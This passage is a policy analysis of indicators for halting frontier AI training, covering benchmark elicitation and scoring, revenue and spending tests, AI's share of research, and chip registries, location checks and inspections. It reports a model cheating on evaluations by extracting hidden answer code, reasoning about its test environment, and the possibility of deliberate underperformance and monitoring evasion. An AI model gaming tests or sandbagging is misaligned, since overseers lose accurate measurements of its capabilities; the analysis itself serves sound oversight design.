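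OpenAI had already found the same effect with an earlier model. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% after OpenAI changed two settings. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, as the company's own products do.

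OpenAI looked into the low score because it was embarrassing, and it had the expertise to find the cause. If a high score would trigger a halt, a low score would benefit the developer, and the people best able to find a mistake would have little reason to look for it.

### Scoring

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. During its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

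| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

None of these ways of scoring cheating is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts removes most of the evidence about long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

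Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the standard method put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. A trigger at 50 hours would have halted training under two of the three methods but not under the standard one. METR considers none of the figures robust. It based its conclusion that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores that OpenAI supplied, so its judgement was not fully independent of the developer.

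The SWE-bench audits show that ordinary grading mistakes can raise or lower scores. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the full set. For example, some tests required a specific function name that the problem description never mentioned. If nobody could solve the flawed problems honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

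Prior exposure to the answers raised scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included information about a later release of the software. Low grades for correct work and high grades for remembered work partly cancelled out, so the overall score could look plausible without measuring either.

One flaw in SWE-Bench Pro was that some tests let incomplete repairs pass. Human reviewers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks, while OpenAI's automated review put the share at 4.1%. Models passed 80.3% of the tasks although about 30% were broken, so at least a tenth of all tasks must have been broken ones that models passed.

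The answer formats a grader accepts can also affect a model's score. When the testing company Artificial Analysis began accepting multiple-choice replies in the form "The best answer is A", the overall score of another Llama 4 model, Scout, rose from 36 to 43, while Maverick's rose by only one point.

### Publication

Arena's operators say their policy prevents developers from reporting the highest score they got in testing, because the site publishes only the score of the model that a developer releases. Willison replied that this misses the main problem, which is that a developer can test dozens of models and release only the one with the best score.

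Benchmark scores can also mislead when they are repeated without the conditions that produced them. OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article from the technology news site TNW, describes how that figure spread alongside a score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. Astra scored 62.7% with that same harness. That is still a very large improvement, but a policymaker who saw only the two headline figures would overestimate it.

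Outside testers may not be free to publish either. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says their review covered only confidential information and did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

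### Evidence of scores that are too low

In several of these cases, the test understated what the model could do. AISI's smaller budgets missed successes, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about a third as high with the official ARC-AGI-3 harness as with other settings, and faulty tests rejected working code. In each case, someone made an honest mistake or chose a cheaper or more uniform test. There is no public evidence that a developer has lowered a score to avoid a rule, which is unsurprising while no rule imposes a halt.

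OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" when it could have argued for a lower rating, which is evidence against the worry that developers will game these indicators. But the rating hurt the company much less than a halt would have, because it could still release the model.

Deliberate underperformance, by a developer or by a model that recognises a test, would add to these errors, and METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. A model must have a capability to earn a high score honestly, but it can have the capability and still score low if the tester does not bring it out. A halt rule should therefore use the highest valid score that anyone obtains, not an average or the developer's preferred figure.

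### Independent testing

An outside evaluator removes the developer's direct control over most of these choices. For example, OpenAI gave METR access to the two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and the model's raw reasoning, along with a guide to setting up OpenAI's own harness and answers to questions about risk. METR praised the company for sharing information about its internal incidents. But METR reached the model through OpenAI's servers, and it says that checking whether a model has learned to evade monitoring would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

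If test results could trigger a halt, the evaluator would need the right to choose which of the developer's saved model versions to test and to report to the regulator without the developer's consent. Without these rights, an evaluator could still catch a bad test but not a developer that substituted a different model. Even this limited outside check is missing when developers rate how much research their own AI systems do.

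Evaluators are also short of staff and money. METR may measure a new model late or skip it because of limited capacity, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. But thorough testing is cheap compared with training. The twelve Astra runs in the ARC-AGI-3 table cost about $360,000 in total, while the computing for a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $225 million at the rental price assumed earlier. A regulator could charge developers for the tests, as long as developers did not choose the evaluator.

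Full access is hardest to arrange between rival states. An inspector who holds a model's weights can copy them, so neither the United States nor China is likely to hand them over. An evaluator could test the model inside the developer's building on machines that both sides have checked, but would then need staff there for every test.

Keeping test items secret addresses the problem of models having already seen the questions. OpenAI found that models could reproduce answers from SWE-bench Verified word for word, and it now favours tests that experts write privately. Secrecy also prevents a developer from preparing a model for particular questions, whether it wants a high score or a low one. But the items may not stay secret for long. Singh and colleagues point out that a developer that runs its model on its own servers receives every question people put to it on Chatbot Arena. In their experiment,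 filling 70% of a model's fine-tuning data with material from the site raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objects that this was a fixed test of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to its leaderboard. The result is still a good reason for evaluators to replace items after each use or to test models on machines the developer cannot monitor.

### Standards, test dates and margins

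A minimum elicitation standard would set the least effort that counts as a test. It could require a version of the model that does not refuse, fine-tuning on the kind of task being tested, the developer's best harness as well as a common one, and a token budget. The budget is the hardest part to set because the newest models keep improving as it grows. The rule could require testers to raise the budget until the score levels off, rather than specify a fixed number. AISI's results suggest that some models' scores would not level off at any budget a regulator could afford, and the evaluator would then have to report the score as a lower bound.

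Singh and colleagues recommend that leaderboards permanently publish every result, including those for private variants, and limit each developer to about three variants at a time. Arena agreed to label a score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes arrived if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. This remedy is weaker, but it is useful to test a model again after it has been selected, because the new test removes the luck from the selection.

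The rules for a halt could require developers to report every capability test to the regulator, even if the results could not be published for security reasons. The regulator would then see all 27 variants and apply the trigger to the highest score. Private tests look like ordinary use of the model, so the regulator could not easily detect unreported ones and would depend on the developer's logs and on staff willing to report omissions. If the evaluator tested all the saved versions itself, it would not need to know about the earlier tests.

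The evaluator should also set the test dates, because a developer could have its model tested before the last stage of post-training and then improve it. Scores go out of date even without a new base model. Cursor's Composer gained about six points on a coding test in two months this way, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score nearly tripled with no change to the model. Evaluators could test at unannounced times during training and again after any major change to the model or its tools. The rule should also suspend training if a required test is overdue. Otherwise an evaluator's backlog, such as METR's, would give the developer more time to train.

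None of this removes the error completely, so the trigger has to be lower than the level drafters consider dangerous. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol give some idea of how much lower. The model's time horizon was about six times as long when METR discarded the cheating attempts as when it counted them as failures. To allow for an error of that size, drafters who considered a 60-hour horizon dangerous would set the trigger at 10 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would then have crossed it even under the standard rule, and Claude Opus 4.6 probably would have too. METR did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research, so developers would have lost a useful generation of models because of the margin.

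Another approach is to compare the trigger with the top of the confidence interval, so that the margin is wide only when the measurement is poor. Under METR's standard rule, the top of the interval for GPT-5.6 Sol is 40 hours. If the cheating attempts are discarded, it is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work, which would set off any trigger drafters are likely to choose.

Pausing training after an inconclusive test would halt a model that no one has shown to be dangerous. But letting training continue would create worse incentives, because an inconclusive result would then benefit a developer as much as a low score. If training had to pause until evaluators got a usable result, the developer would want to help them get one.

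## Revenue, spending and AI's share of research as indicators

Compute counts and test scores describe a particular model, so a developer can lower either by changing what it counts or which version it submits. A rule that applies to the company instead of the model can avoid some of this gaming. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that American law should regulate large AI developers rather than individual models, much as it already regulates banks partly by size.

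The companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models, so lawmakers would have to revise a company-based trigger less often. Some dangers also don't come from a single model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable training method from thieves, or run hundreds of small models together when none of them used enough compute to be covered. And if the law applied only to models with dangerous capabilities, developers would have a reason not to look for those capabilities.

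Ball and Ramakrishnan were not designing a halt. In a halt, a company's size could determine which developers the rule covers, but another indicator would have to determine when they stop training, because size cannot show when a company's models have become dangerous.

### The revenue test

California's SB 53 classifies a developer above the compute threshold as "large", which brings heavier duties, if its gross revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. The March 2026 amendments replaced this spending test with California's revenue test.

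Revenue is hard to game because a company can lower it only by turning away customers or deceiving its auditors, investors and tax authorities. Splitting a training run among three cloud providers or relabelling training as research doesn't change it. But a revenue test defeats these methods only if it is the sole test. Both states apply it on top of the compute test, so a developer that kept its compute count below 10²⁶ by relabelling would escape the heavier duties whatever it earned.

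On its own, though, a revenue trigger would miss some important developers. A company can raise the roughly $225 million needed for a training run of 10²⁶ operations before it has any customers. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. Government laboratories have budgets but no sales. The trigger would even favour a developer that kept its strongest model in-house over one that sold it.

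New companies benefit from the delay. One that began selling in January 2027 and earned $2 billion that year would not count as large until January 2028.

Both laws count a developer's revenue together with that of its affiliates, meaning companies that control it, that it controls, or that share its owner. If an established technology company sets up a new AI subsidiary, the parent's revenue counts from the first day. A group also can't lower its counted revenue by splitting sales among subsidiaries. The rule doesn't affect an independent start-up, or an investor that pays for the training without controlling the developer.

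### Research spending and compute budgets

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger is $1 billion of spending on advanced AI research and development, either in the previous calendar year or planned for the current one. This would cover a laboratory with no customers, and including planned spending would cover a new company in its first year. The total includes salaries, data, failed experiments and every kind of training, so moving compute among these would not lower it.

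A developer could divide the spending among several legal entities, for example by putting $800 million of a $2.4 billion total in each of three subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators know how to look past such arrangements, as when they treat banks under common control as one. They also expect evasion to be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier.

A developer can understate its spending through ordinary accounting, without using shell companies. Suppose it buys $2 billion of chips and writes them off over five years. Its accounts show a cost of $400 million a year, although it paid the full price in the first year. If the rule counts cash instead, the developer can rent the chips from a partner or pay for their use with shares. It can also book research as the cost of serving customers, because the same chips do both jobs. To detect this, an auditor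 would need the contracts and the chip logs as well as the accounts.

A fixed sum of money also becomes outdated faster than a fixed number of operations. At the rates of hardware and software progress used earlier, a billion dollars buys about four times as much effective compute after one year and about 17 times as much after two. This matters little to Ball and Ramakrishnan, because they want to cover whoever leads the field and the leaders' spending is rising. A halt would have to lower the sum every year, as it would a compute ceiling.

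A budget for all of a company's research compute avoids the accounting problems, and OpenAI has published evidence for setting limits that broadly. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the week after OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, the chips allocated to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. Researchers had found other uses for the chips and weren't evading the restriction, but a halt that applied to one model would also shift compute to other models.

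A company-wide budget still has to separate research from serving customers, and drafters would probably want to exempt safety research. Anthropic put about 6% of its AI research compute into safety work in a sample week in July, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* An exemption would give all developers a reason to classify more of their research as safety work.

### How Anthropic measures AI's share of its research

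AI's share of AI research is meant to be a warning sign of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors and progress may speed up too quickly for officials to respond.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, is the most detailed attempt to measure that share. It builds on work by Epoch AI, which divided the work of an AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rated from 0 to 5 how far current AI systems automate each one. Epoch AI called this a first attempt. Three levels matter most:

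- At AL3, "collaborates", AI does large portions of a task under close human direction.
- At AL4, "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises.
- At AL5, AI works with no human involved.

Anthropic had its own models rate records of its work, including Slack messages and other internal documents, on this scale. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

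The result depends heavily on which level of AI involvement counts. Anthropic would still be far from a 50% trigger that counted only work Claude leads, but would already have crossed one that also counted collaboration. The boundary between levels is also easy to move. A researcher who gives an agent one broad instruction and checks the result is supervising, while one who gives five narrower instructions for the same job is directing closely. A developer that wanted a lower figure could ask its staff to break up their instructions, which would hardly slow the research.

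AI's measured share of research also depends on how work is sampled and counted. Suppose a team has ten tasks in a week. AI leads six coding tasks that would each take a person an hour, and people lead four tasks that take 34 hours in total. AI's share is 60% by number of tasks but 15% by hours. The choice of records can also shift the figure in either direction. Slack mostly captures work that people discuss, whereas records of agent activity would include the work of the about 30,000 agents that Anthropic had working at any one time in August.

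The result also depends on the rater. If a fifth of the work lies close to the boundary between AL3 and AL4, a strict rater and a lenient one could differ by 20 percentage points on the same records. Claude may also judge work by Claude too generously. If a developer replaces its rating model between two measurements, it could mistake the change of rater for a change in the work unless it rates the old records again with the new model.

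### OpenAI's and Google's measures

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded and left out sessions with uncertain outcomes. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, so whether OpenAI has met its goal depends on how much human help such a system is allowed.

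OpenAI also counted how long its agents ran. By mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, so agents accounted for about 76% of the combined working time.

Google's best-known figure is from October 2024, when its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. The figure covered all of Google's products, not just AI research.

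| Company | Measure | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Research work that Claude leads | 26% (August 2026) |
| Anthropic | Research work in which Claude at least collaborates | Over 90% (August 2026) |
| Anthropic | Merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80% (May 2026) |
| OpenAI | Agents' share of combined working time | About 76% (August 2026) |
| Google | New code that AI generated | Over 25% (October 2024) |

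These figures can't be used to rank the companies, because each measures something different. Code shares are the easiest to collect and probably the least useful, since they approach 100% while people still choose the experiments. Anthropic cautions in *When AI builds itself* that lines of code overstate the gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied standard economic models to Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code per day. He concluded that, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree.

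### The test of a doubled pace

Anthropic also asks whether AI has produced a sustained doubling in the speed of its research. Speed is closer than AI's share of research to what a regulator fears, because a company could automate most tasks and still be held back by the rest. But speed is harder to measure. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In its May review, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

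Anthropic's August risk report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it said that an overall factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

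This shows how much information is lost when a reading is close to a single cut-off and the public sees only which side it fell on. It does not prove that Anthropic shaded the number, since the company's best estimate was below two.

METR then spent eleven weeks inside the company and published its own estimate on 5 November. It compared the growth of Anthropic's benchmark index since October 2025 with the earlier rate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) give the results under different choices:

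| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's earlier figure, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7× |
| METR's main benchmark estimate, with those models | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4× |
| METR, across other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1× to 2.9× |

Only the top of these ranges is above two, yet METR's overall judgement was "around twice", and it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. In informal polls, staff estimated their own productivity gain at about 12 times, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

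The result also depends on the baseline. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's August report compared its pace with what it would be without AI, while METR's benchmark estimate compares it with the company's past pace. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If that share applies to the increase of 0.9 over the old rate, AI alone accounts for a pace of about 1.7 times the old rate, so the same data could pass one version of the test and fail the other.

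The choice of benchmarks also adds uncertainty. Epoch AI's capability index differs from Anthropic's version, and Todd's best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks while Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics. A developer that chose its own index could pick the one that rises more slowly.

Requiring a doubling to be "sustained" reduces the risk of a false alarm but delays the response. If officials wait six months to confirm that a doubling has lasted, the developer makes a year's worth of progress at the old rate in that time.

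### What an auditor would need

To check a figure like the 26%, an outsider would need:

- work records and agent logs that the auditor samples, so that the company does not pick them
- the rating instructions and the rating model, along with a set of tasks that human experts have rated independently
- the older records, for rating again with the same model
- scores for unreleased models and data on compute and headcount, to separate AI's effect from other causes.

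METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models. This is the closest any outsider is known to have come to auditing a claim about AI's share of research, but METR audited speed rather than share. Nobody outside Anthropic is known to have re-rated the work records behind its index. Anthropic thinks other laboratories could reproduce its method with third-party validation, according to Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. It has also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to that of its employees.

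METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers have to trust the evaluators' judgement. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster.

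His argument has some force, and it would apply equally to a halt. A national regulator could read the full evidence and publish only its conclusion, but a rival government would want to see the evidence before it stopped its own developers, and would learn from it how to speed them up.

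## Chips, power and data centres as indicators

A rival government would need far less help to check a developer's hardware than to check the speed of its research. Chip makers keep sales records, electricity companies meter power, and satellites photograph buildings. Large data centres are expensive and hard to move, so a developer can't lower a hardware indicator as easily as a test score. But hardware indicators give only an upper limit on how much a developer could train. They don't show whether the chips are training a model or answering customers.

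### A registry from factory to disposal

A chip registry lists AI chips with their owners and locations. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, each government would have 120 days to find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents on its territory and bring it into a declared site. It would then list each site's location, the type and number of chips, and serial numbers where available, and update the list every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. Despite the 120-day deadline, the draft's timetable allows up to two years to find the smallest clusters.

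Tracking new chips is feasible because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them, and three firms supply their fast memory. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this kind of tracking to keep working as compute thresholds fall, because it follows each chip individually.

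A registry can record individual chips, but it misses those that left the legal supply chain or were sold before records began. Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million AI chips in the world, of which public information links 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

Starting a chip registry early would reduce this gap. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months. If that continued, a registry that recorded only new chips would cover about half of the world's AI compute after nine months and three-quarters after eighteen.

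### What smuggling implies for a registry

US export controls are the closest thing to a trial of such a registry. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to China, and buyers give manufacturers documents about the final destination. An indictment described in the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) accuses Greg Lui, a computer company owner, of using false documents to send servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. The packing list for one order showed 27 servers going to Kuala Lumpur. Prosecutors say an associate told a Malaysian official soon afterwards that all 27 had gone to China. A registry that relied on the shipping documents would still list them in Malaysia.

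Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total in two ways. One is to add up the chips in indictments and press investigations, then adjust for false allegations and undetected cases. The other is to multiply the number of resellers in China by how much each one sells. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank whose method Epoch AI partly follows, found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS calls these data "patchy and likely unreliable". The table gives central estimates in H100-equivalents, as Epoch AI reports them.

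| Source | 2024 | 2025 | Total through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

The estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk also built on the CNAS figure. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the total runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Most of that uncertainty is about what share of smuggling has become public, which Epoch AI puts between 10% and 80%. The publicly alleged cases total nearly 300,000, about half of it from one case involving the server maker Super Micro.

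Nobody is known to have published a measured total of smuggled chips for 2026, but trade data released that year support the idea of large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Customs offices can classify the same goods differently, so the gap does not prove smuggling. The US Commerce Department has since said that exports of advanced chips to five more countries would need a licence, with some exceptions, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*.

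Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's AI compute, so a registry that missed only those chips would cover 97% of it. That is still not enough for a halt, because a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, less than 0.05% of the world's stock, could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in about 12 days.

The Chinese government may know about the smuggled chips, and it could declare all of them if it joined an agreement. But American officials could not check the declaration against sales records. The interval around Epoch AI's estimate is so wide that China could leave out several hundred thousand H100-equivalents and still report a plausible number.

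### Location checks

Location checks would let a regulator confirm a registry entry without sending anyone to the site. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip replies using a secret key stored inside it. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. If a chip replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres. An exchange with a chip in Beijing, about 4,300 kilometres away, would take at least 29 milliseconds. An owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away but cannot speed it up to make the chip seem closer.

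A location check works for a single chip, but it gives only a rough position and doesn't show what the chip is doing. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the chip's key could fake its location. Rahman adds that current chips don't have the feature and that owners could add it only to chips with suitable firmware. A regulator would notice if many newer chips stopped answering location checks at once. Older chips that never had the feature would give no such warning, and a developer could combine them with newer ones.

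Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developing a version that could withstand a capable government would take two to five years, though weaker versions might take only months. They are optimistic that retrofitting existing chips would take one to two years if governments were already tracking them.

### Limits on cluster size and memory

A cluster limit caps the computing capacity an owner may keep outside a declared or licensed site. Scher and colleagues set theirs at 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, because few individuals own that much and a single cluster of that size would need two years to reach their training ceiling of 10²⁴ operations. Two other proposals limit speed instead, with Miotti and colleagues banning clusters above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or about 10,000 H100s, and Aguirre banning those above 10²⁰. Both set a training ceiling of 10²⁷ operations. A cluster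 at Miotti and colleagues' speed limit would take more than three years to reach it, but one at Aguirre's limit would take less than four months, so Aguirre's limit adds little protection against an illegal run.

A limit on speed alone leaves a gap because chips also differ in memory. A model has to fit in the memory of the chips that train it. Rahman gives the example of 50 older chips that together are about as fast as 16 H100s but have 4,000 gigabytes of memory instead of 1,280. A developer with many small sites could use such chips to train a much larger model at each site while staying below the limit.

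He therefore proposed registering any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in speed or memory, and the draft agreement now includes a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes. Rahman estimates that this would cut the largest model that fits at an unregistered site from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. It would raise the cost of a dispersed run of 10²⁵ operations by roughly half.

Neither limit reveals a cluster that its owner has not declared. Rahman calculates that two linked sites of 16 H100s each, with about $1.6 million of hardware, could together perform more than 10²⁴ operations within two years. The draft would treat them as one cluster, but an inspector would have to find both sites and show that they were working together.

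### Power, heat and satellite images

AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so large sites need cooling equipment that satellites can photograph and heat sensors can detect. Smaller sites look much more like other buildings. The training times below are based on Scher and colleagues' assumptions that chips calculate with 8-bit numbers and run at half their peak speed.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Outward signs | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP |
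|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled units | 1.2 days | 12 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 12 days | 117 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 117 days | 3.2 years |

Outsiders can find most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly by satellite. An image classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones, though there were only four. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents stands out because it needs a lot of cooling for a small building. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on one public study and that intelligence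 agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

A training limit of 10²⁵ FLOP is much easier to enforce with satellite imagery than a limit of 10²⁴. A site with 1,000 chips, which satellites could easily miss, would take almost four months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP but less than two weeks to pass 10²⁴.

Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures, but they need permission to enter the airspace and see only the outside of a building. Electricity records show that data centres draw a heavy load that barely changes between day and night. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories have the same pattern, and American officials have identified 137 large mining sites in the United States. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit. Above 0.1 megawatts there are 10,000 to 30,000, alongside millions of ordinary businesses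 that use similar amounts of electricity.

All of these figures assume that the owner makes no effort to hide the site. Concealment could keep even much larger sites from view.

### Capacity and use

Suppose a company declares a site of 10,000 H100s and says that it only runs finished models for customers. The registry entry, chip locations and satellite images all match the declaration, and none of these would change if the company used the site to train a 10²⁵ FLOP model in 12 days. A halt triggered by capacity alone would shut down sites that only serve customers, while an exemption for inference would let a developer train models at a site it had declared for inference.

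The earlier study of power and temperature data found that readings from chips can help distinguish training from serving customers, but an owner can tamper with readings from its own machines. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the network instead. Chips could be divided into groups of 128, for example, with fast connections within each group and very slow connections to everything else. Text answers need little bandwidth, whereas large training runs normally need a lot, so the site could serve customers but could not train efficiently across groups. Inspectors would need physical access but would not need to see the company's code.

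Limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips looks like a weaker idea now than when it was published in 2024. In Rahman's simulations, dispersed sites can train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations using less than 40 megabits per second each, less than an ordinary American home connection. A single group of 128 H100s could also reach 10²⁴ operations in about three months without any outside connection. Enforcing the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose would require a much tighter limit and smaller groups.

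If inspectors can't confirm what a site is doing, the draft agreement requires its owner to switch off the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten consider complete shutdown the only reliable fallback, but it would also cut off every customer the site serves.

### Companies and states

A company has to buy its chips, hire people who may talk, and obey a government that can search its premises. Rahman estimates that hiding a training run as large as the one for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model across small sites would take about $441 million of hardware, and he expects investigators to notice private purchases that large. They would be much less likely to notice the $1.6 million of hardware needed for a run of 10²⁴ operations.

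A state can refuse overflights, control electricity records, and decide which buildings foreign inspectors may enter. It may also be able to make its own chips, as China already does. However, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, US controls on chipmaking equipment make large-scale production more expensive, and Chinese developers will probably prefer Western chips for at least the next few years. Foreign sales records would miss the Chinese-made chips, so a complete registry would need inspectors in Chinese factories. The draft agreement would halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track, but China would have to enforce the halt on its own territory.

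Koopmanschap and Barten judge that tracking new chips is feasible, and that finding hidden sites will be the first task to fail as thresholds drop. They leave out legal and political obstacles and don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. The smuggling estimates suggest that these omissions matter, since chips were smuggled on a large scale despite a concentrated supply chain.

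### Inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence

Because hardware measures miss small sites and hidden uses, the verification studies add a second layer that relies on people. Rahman rates how well some of these measures would work against dispersed training if governments adopted them:

| Measure | Against private actors | Against states | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Inventories could start now; secure location checks are years away |
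| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Needs a rule, not new technology |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Need access, not new technology |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Could start now |

A challenge inspection is a visit at short notice to a site that another party suspects. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the host country must open the site within 24 hours, and officials may search people and vehicles that leave in the meantime. But the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own sites. The host must also approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 inspections a year. At that rate, checking 1,000 suspicious buildings would take 50 years, so inspectors would need good leads.

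Inspectors can also be deceived once they arrive. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors accuse three people of diverting $2.5 billion of servers and using fake equipment to mislead an American inspector (Choudhury, 2026, *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*). The company's co-founder pleaded not guilty (NDTV Profit, *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*). An inspector who checked serial numbers or ran a location check on the chips would be harder to fool than one who only counted boxes.

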